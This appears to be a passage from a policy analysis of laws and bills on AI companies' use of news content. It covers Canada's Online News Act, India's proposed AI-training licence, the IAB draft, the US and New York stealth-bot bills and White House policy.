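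The government's position is less clear. Legree's *News Media Canada sees 'zero evidence' of shift* (2026) reported that in August the head of News Media Canada, a publishers' group, saw no evidence that the government was abandoning the act. But by November the minister responsible, Marc Miller, was conceding that the act and a similar law on streaming "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped", according to MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026). *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), a letter to Miller from the trade union Unifor, objects to reports that Canada nearly agreed to exempt Meta before trade talks broke down in August.

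Meanwhile, Canadian taxpayers are paying more. Geist (2026), in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, calculates that the latest federal budget contains about C$1.5 billion for culture and news, including half a billion in tax credits for journalists' wages. Geist, a law professor and longtime critic of the act, concludes that the government has largely abandoned its attempt to make the platforms pay.

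### India's compulsory licence for AI

India's proposal is closer to the IAB draft because it concerns AI training, but it would take away copyright holders' right to refuse. A committee set up by the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published it on 8 December 2025. According to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*, AI developers could train on any copyrighted work they had accessed lawfully, but would owe royalties set under the law. The committee rejected an exception that would have let developers train without paying.

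Under India's draft policy, publishers couldn't opt out. One non-profit body would collect royalties for members and non-members, according to LexisNexis' *DPIIT committee on AI and copyright suggests compromise position on data mining* (2025). A government-appointed committee would set the rates, which companies or publishers could challenge in court, according to Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026). Developers would pay only once they launched a product commercially, according to Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model*. A developer that gave its model away might therefore owe nothing.

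The plan has since stalled. The committee promised a second paper by February 2026, but *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported in October that the committee still hadn't prepared one. No publisher has received a royalty, and the government hasn't set a rate.

A court ruling has also weakened publishers' position. On 24 July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI's request to stop OpenAI from training on its articles while their lawsuit continued. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* reports the judge's preliminary view that OpenAI's training counted as fair dealing, India's narrower counterpart to fair use. He thought developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if it required licences from many sources.

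That is a good argument against requiring thousands of separate negotiations, but a weaker one against the committee's plan, under which a developer would need only one licence. But if the court still takes the judge's view after hearing the full case, Indian publishers will probably need a new statute to be paid for AI training.

### Would AI companies walk away too?

The IAB draft contains neither a levy nor a duty to bargain, so an AI company could avoid it much as Meta avoided the Canadian act. The company could stop fetching pages from sites that hadn't consented. That would satisfy a publisher that mainly wanted to stop AI summaries, but the publisher wouldn't be paid.

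Publishers would probably lose fewer readers than they did in Spain or Canada. Google News and Facebook sent people to publishers' sites, whereas AI apps send very few. If Google removed its AI summaries to avoid liability, many publishers would probably gain readers, judging by Agarwal and Sen's experiment. The risk is greater for a site that loses its place in AI answers while its competitors keep theirs.

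AI companies may also find it harder than Meta did to give up news. Meta said news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. A chatbot is less useful if it can't answer questions about this morning's events, and Anthropic's election deal with the Associated Press shows that AI companies will sometimes pay for current information. But a company could license one news agency and a few newspapers and ignore other publishers, which would resemble the early Australian deals.

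The draft avoids Spain's worst mistake by letting publishers consent for free, and Germany's experience suggests that many would. The draft's rule against coerced consent might not help them much, because a publisher would have to sue Google while relying on the company for most of its readers. Competition rules like Britain's could help more, because they forbid Google from retaliating in its search results.

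Meta could remove Canadian news links within weeks, but an AI company can't easily remove articles from a model it has already trained. That ought to strengthen publishers' position, but the IAB draft probably doesn't cover pages scraped before the law takes effect, so a company could probably keep its existing models, stop scraping and owe nothing.

A charge on revenue would close that gap. If Congress applied Australia's method to AI, a company would owe a share of its AI income regardless of what it had scraped or when. Publishers wouldn't have to detect bots or prove their losses, but they would have to accept a government formula, and Australia's rewards newsrooms. A travel blog or recipe site would get nothing under that formula but could sue under the IAB draft.

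An American law would also face different political pressure. Canada and Australia were charging mostly American companies, which could ask Washington to defend them in trade talks. Those companies couldn't use trade talks to fight a law passed by Congress, though they could lobby Congress directly. If Congress did make AI companies pay American publishers, the United States would find it harder to object when other countries demanded payment for their own publishers.

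## What has Congress done since February 2026?

Congress has passed no law on AI scraping since the IAB released its draft, and no member appears to have introduced the draft as a bill. Publishers have campaigned instead for the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which would penalise the use of bots that hide their identity but wouldn't make AI companies pay for the content they scrape. The bill has Republican and Democratic sponsors in both the House and the Senate. Unless Congress passes it within weeks, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

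### The search for a sponsor

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, which then gets a number and goes to a committee. There is no sign that the IAB draft has a number, so the term in the IAB's press release, "proposed draft legislation", still seems right. Some early coverage was confusing. AdExchanger, for example, wrote that Cohen "introduced" the act, but he had only presented it on a stage in California.

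Cohen didn't name the two senators whose offices had asked to talk, and nothing public shows that either took the draft further. Hawley and Blumenthal already had S. 2367 to promote, which may have made them less likely to sponsor the IAB's draft, even though it copies much of their bill.

The IAB is also poorly placed to win support for the draft. A senator who sponsored it would expect the IAB to secure its industry's backing, but the group's largest members include Google and Meta, which both develop AI. Someone may still be working on a version in private.

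### What the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would ban

Laurel Lee and Gus Bilirakis, both Florida Republicans, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act on 23 July 2026. The official House record lists it as H.R. 9915 and shows that it went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Brown (2026) reported in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* that the bill was still in committee two months later. According to AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission*, the bill was written by the News/Media Alliance, a trade association for more than 2,000 media brands.

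The bill defines a stealth bot as one that visits a site without first disclosing its identity and purpose. A bot must send an accurate user-agent string, the line of text that identifies a browser or bot. It must also disclose how its owner plans to use the page, such as indexing it for search, training a model on it or retrieving it to answer a question.

Bilirakis's office describes the bill as requiring crawlers to identify themselves. The text is narrower than that, as Brown points out, because it doesn't ban every unidentified bot. It contains two prohibitions:

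- Nobody may use a stealth bot in a way that is reasonably likely to "damage, impair, or burden" a site's technical or commercial operation.
- Nobody may intentionally disguise a bot as a human visitor for use with a generative AI model or service.

The second prohibition doesn't require harm. It would cover a scraping service that poses as an ordinary person using Chrome and sells the pages to an AI developer, even if the site never noticed the visits.

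The word "commercial" could make the first prohibition much broader than it looks. Bots that overload a server clearly burden a site's technical operation. But if an unidentified bot fetches a single article, and a chatbot then gives its readers an answer that replaces a visit, the publisher would argue that this burdens its business. The AI company would reply that the bill covers how bots access a site, and that a single request burdens nobody, however the article is used afterwards. The company's reading fits the bill's wording better. If a court adopted it, the first prohibition would not cover most of the harm that publishers attribute to AI summaries.

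### Who would enforce it

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could sue for a penalty of up to $53,000 per violation, a cap that would rise with inflation. It could also ask a court to stop the conduct. It would have six years from the violation to bring a case.

The bill doesn't explain how to count violations. In the earlier example, licensing the travel site's 500 articles would have cost $60,000. The maximum penalty for a company whose disguised bot copied them all would be $26.5 million if each request counted as a violation, but $53,000, less than the licence, if the whole visit counted as one. The FTC couldn't settle the matter with a regulation, because the text Lee introduced in the House denies it the power to issue any. The same text lets states enforce "a regulation promulgated under" the ban, wording that is probably left over from another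 bill.

State attorneys general could sue too. They would have to notify the FTC, and they couldn't sue a defendant over a violation while a federal case about it was pending. A state could seek damages or restitution on behalf of its residents, which is the only way the bill might bring a publisher any money. The travel site couldn't sue under the bill itself. It would have to persuade an official to take up its case over others in the state, including fraud and data breaches.

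### How it compares with the IAB draft

| | IAB draft | House bill on stealth bots |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Get consent before using pages for generative AI | Disclose the bot's identity and purpose |
| What it protects | Copyrighted content | Any website or online service |
| Who can sue | The publisher | The FTC and the states |
| Money | The publisher's loss plus the company's profits, with treble damages in some cases | Up to $53,000 per violation, and compensation if a state sues |
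| Ignoring robots.txt | Triples damages | No rule |
| Fair use | Superseded | Unchanged |
| State law | Overrides laws on ownership of intellectual property | Unchanged |

The two proposals overlap only where a company lies about its bot. Under the House bill, an AI company that disclosed its bot's identity and purpose could keep fetching pages that robots.txt forbids. The site could still sue for copyright infringement, and the company could still claim fair use.

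The House bill would also have very little effect on Google, which could presumably comply by stating that Googlebot collects pages for both search and AI. Unlike the IAB draft, the bill would give Google no reason to separate crawling for search from crawling for AI.

Supporters think disclosure would lead to payment indirectly, because a site that can recognise a bot can block it, and a company that needs the pages would then have to negotiate. The News/Media Alliance calls the bill the first step towards a "well-functioning marketplace for news content" on its campaign page, *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center*. Amelia Binder of Axel Springer, which owns Politico and Business Insider, told AdExchanger that publishers "need this first line of defense".

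That could work for a newspaper with exclusive reporting if the disguised scraping stops, but probably not for a site that AI companies can easily replace.

But disclosure would make the kind of lawsuit the IAB proposes easier to win, because the site's own logs would contain much of the evidence. If Congress wanted to adopt the IAB's approach later, it would have good reason to pass a disclosure rule first.

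### The publishers' campaign

The bill requires neither permission nor compensation, though sponsors and supporters often describe it as if it did more. Bilirakis said it was wrong for AI bots to profit from journalism "without permission or compensation" in a release from his office, *Bilirakis, Lee, and Foushee Introduce Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026).

The same release names 13 supporters, including News Corp, Condé Nast, Hearst Magazines and The New York Times, whose companies all belong to the IAB. The IAB itself is not listed. Another supporter, Reddit, sells access to its users' posts, so it has an interest in stopping anyone from taking them anonymously.

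In late September, executives from more than 300 news publishers went to Washington to lobby for the bill, according to Stan (2026), in *300 publishers take their fight against AI stealth bots to Congress*. They included the chief executives of Condé Nast and USA Today Co. The News/Media Alliance, which wrote the bill, organised the trip. It also supplies an editorial, "Stop the Bad Bots to Save the News", which newspapers can run under the name of its president, Danielle Coffey, or adapt as their own.

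Some of the publishers' complaints have little to do with copyright. Binder said that a quarter of Politico's hosting costs are now spent on managing bots. Conan Gallaty, who runs the Tampa Bay Times, said bot traffic reduces the paper's ability to serve customers. Bots cause these problems even if no AI system ever uses the pages, and the problems are easier to explain to a member of Congress than lost licence fees.

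Coffey also raised national security, because many of the bots come from Russia and China. That argument may win votes, but it is a weaker one for this bill, since the FTC would find it very hard to collect a penalty from an anonymous operator in either country.

On 18 November, Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, and Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced a Senate bill with the same name. In a statement carried by Targeted News Service, Wicker presented it as a way to protect Americans' intellectual property. That day 131 organisations sent the two senators a letter of support, according to News/Media Alliance's *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026). Editor and Publisher's *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill* reports that the letter asked other senators to co-sponsor the bill. It is unclear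 whether the IAB signed the letter.

The alliance had an easier task than the IAB. It represents publishers and doesn't have to keep Google happy, and it asked Congress for something Coffey could call "on its face unobjectionable".

### Bots with a reason to hide

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, disagrees with Coffey and came out against the Senate bill within a week. Daly and Noble (2026), in *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn’t Target Bad Bots*, accept that aggressive crawling is a growing problem that can slow websites down or take them offline, but they object to solving it by unmasking all bots.

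The House text supports part of their criticism. It prohibits concealment, not aggressive crawling, so a company wouldn't break this law by sending a bot that declares itself to request thousands of pages a minute. The site could at least block that bot, which is what the bill is meant to make possible.

Some useful work also requires bots that don't identify themselves. Brown gives the example of a researcher who checks whether a shop charges different people different prices by sending automated requests from several places and comparing the answers. If each request announced the study, the shop could hide the differences from the bot. Re:Create, a coalition that favours broad fair use, has argued that the bill would endanger journalists who investigate companies this way.

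The researcher would probably be safe under the first prohibition. A few hundred requests don't burden a large shop's servers, and any embarrassment comes from the published findings, not from how the researcher accessed the site. The second prohibition is more of a threat. If the researcher's software used a language model to read the prices, it would count as a bot posing as a human for use with generative AI, and the bill wouldn't require proof of harm. The bill has no exemption for journalism, research or security testing. Newspapers do this kind of reporting themselves, so the bill could apply to the staff of some of its own supporters.

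An exemption for such investigations would meet the objection without helping commercial scrapers much. Drafting it would take some care, because an AI company could call almost anything research.

The bill would also affect ordinary businesses, such as retailers that check competitors' prices and brands that hire firms to look for counterfeits. It applies to anyone who causes a stealth bot to visit a site, so Brown expects that companies buying data will need to ask how the seller collected it. This could be a burden or a benefit, depending on how much of the data trade now relies on disguised bots.

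### New York's version

In April 2026, State Senator Michael Gianaris of New York introduced a bill similar to the federal one, the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, and the state legislature passed it in June. It protects only news sources. The version on the New York State Senate's site, *Senate Bill S9934A* (2026), would ban stealth crawlers that impair a news source's operation "or otherwise cause a news source economic harm". This test is broader than the federal bill's, and a publisher could more easily apply it to a loss of readers. The first version covered print and digital publications, and an amendment added television and radio.

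Bloomberg Government's headline *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* (2026) was premature because, according to the article, the act needed Governor Kathy Hochul's approval.

Opponents have asked Hochul to veto it. The EFF and other civil society groups objected in a letter that news outlets could get subpoenas to unmask the operators of unidentified bots without showing any misconduct or injury. This power matters to publishers because they can't sue someone they can't identify, and the federal bill gives them nothing like it. But it could also expose a reporter or whistleblower using automated software for good reasons. Requiring some evidence of harm before a court issues a subpoena seems a fair compromise.

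The Internet Archive (2026) joined the call for a veto on 4 August, although anonymous AI bots cause problems for its own servers. It argued that crawlers had helped preserve the web and support research long before AI.

There is no clear report that Hochul has signed or vetoed the act. By 23 November she had decided on a batch of bills, signing 40 and vetoing 21 (Clark, 2026, *Full list*). It is uncertain whether the crawler act was in that batch. One of the vetoed bills would have made generative AI systems warn users that their answers may be wrong. Hochul approved at least five of the 40 in return for lawmakers' agreement to amend them next year, and she could do the same with the crawler act.

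Missouri, Nebraska, Tennessee, Texas and Utah have proposed similar rules, Stan reports. The House text leaves state law in force, so it wouldn't create the single national standard that the News/Media Alliance presents as the federal bill's aim. A company that met the federal standard could still violate New York's bill if Hochul signed it into law.

### Other bills before Congress

There is no sign of a committee vote on S. 2367, the bill that the IAB rewrote. IPWatchdog's *Hawley-Blumenthal Bill Aims to Rein in AI Companies’ Use of Copyrighted Works* (2025) reported that its sponsors introduced the bill less than a week after Hawley held a hearing on AI companies' use of copyrighted works.

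In *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, from the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, Blumenthal argued for S. 2367 on the grounds that people need legal tools of their own and shouldn't have to rely on "government enforcement alone". His argument also counts against the House bill on stealth bots, which relies only on government enforcement.

Two other proposals would give copyright owners more than disclosure by bots. Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich have reintroduced the COPIED Act, which would put journalists, artists and songwriters "back in control of their content", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Blackburn, Heinrich Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Increase Transparency, Combat AI Deepfakes*. Owners could attach a digital record of origin to their work. Training AI on that work without permission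 would then be illegal, and newspapers could sue. That makes the COPIED Act closer to the IAB draft than the bill on stealth bots is. Its protection would depend on publishers labelling their pages and on the labels staying attached when somebody copies the text.

The TRAIN Act, another Senate bill, would let copyright owners subpoena an AI developer's records to find out whether it had trained on their work. That would help publishers prove training, which they can't do from their own logs. Neither bill appears close to passing.

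### The White House

The administration's stated position conflicts with the IAB draft. In March 2026 the White House published its legislative recommendations to Congress, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In it, the administration said it believes that training AI on copyrighted material doesn't violate copyright law, acknowledged that others disagree, and recommended that Congress leave the question to the courts. The Justice Department later supported OpenAI's fair use defence against The New York Times.

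The IAB draft would leave that copyright question to the courts, but the answer would matter much less because publishers could sue under the new law however the courts ruled. The White House probably could not accept this without changing its position.

The framework suggested that Congress consider a less ambitious change, letting copyright owners negotiate with AI companies as a group without breaching antitrust law, so long as Congress didn't decide when a licence was required. This would reduce the antitrust risk for groups such as the Internet Licensing Collective, but it wouldn't oblige any AI company to negotiate with them.

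A disclosure rule is easier to reconcile with the framework because it doesn't touch fair use. But the administration has generally opposed stricter AI regulation, arguing that it could put the United States behind China. AdExchanger saw no guarantee that the House would pass the bill, let alone the Senate.

In February, lawyers forecast "significant headwinds" for the IAB draft. They have been right so far, although the draft has not advanced far enough for Congress to reject it. If the president vetoed such a bill, an override would need two-thirds of each chamber. No proposal on AI and copyright has shown close to that much support.

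### What happens in January

The current two-year Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that haven't passed both chambers by then lapse. Their sponsors can introduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and starts again with referral to committee.

Wicker and Luján introduced their version less than seven weeks before that deadline. A bill can pass that quickly if leaders attach it to a larger bill that Congress must pass in December, such as a spending bill, but there is no sign that they plan to. The late introduction makes more sense as preparation for next year, because it puts a Senate text on the record and gives the News/Media Alliance a reason to recruit co-sponsors who might sign up again.

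S. 2367, the COPIED Act and the TRAIN Act will lapse as well. The Senate terms of Hawley, Blumenthal and Wicker run well past January, so they could reintroduce their bills. The IAB draft never became a bill, so it can't lapse. The IAB can take the same text to the new Congress but will still need a sponsor.
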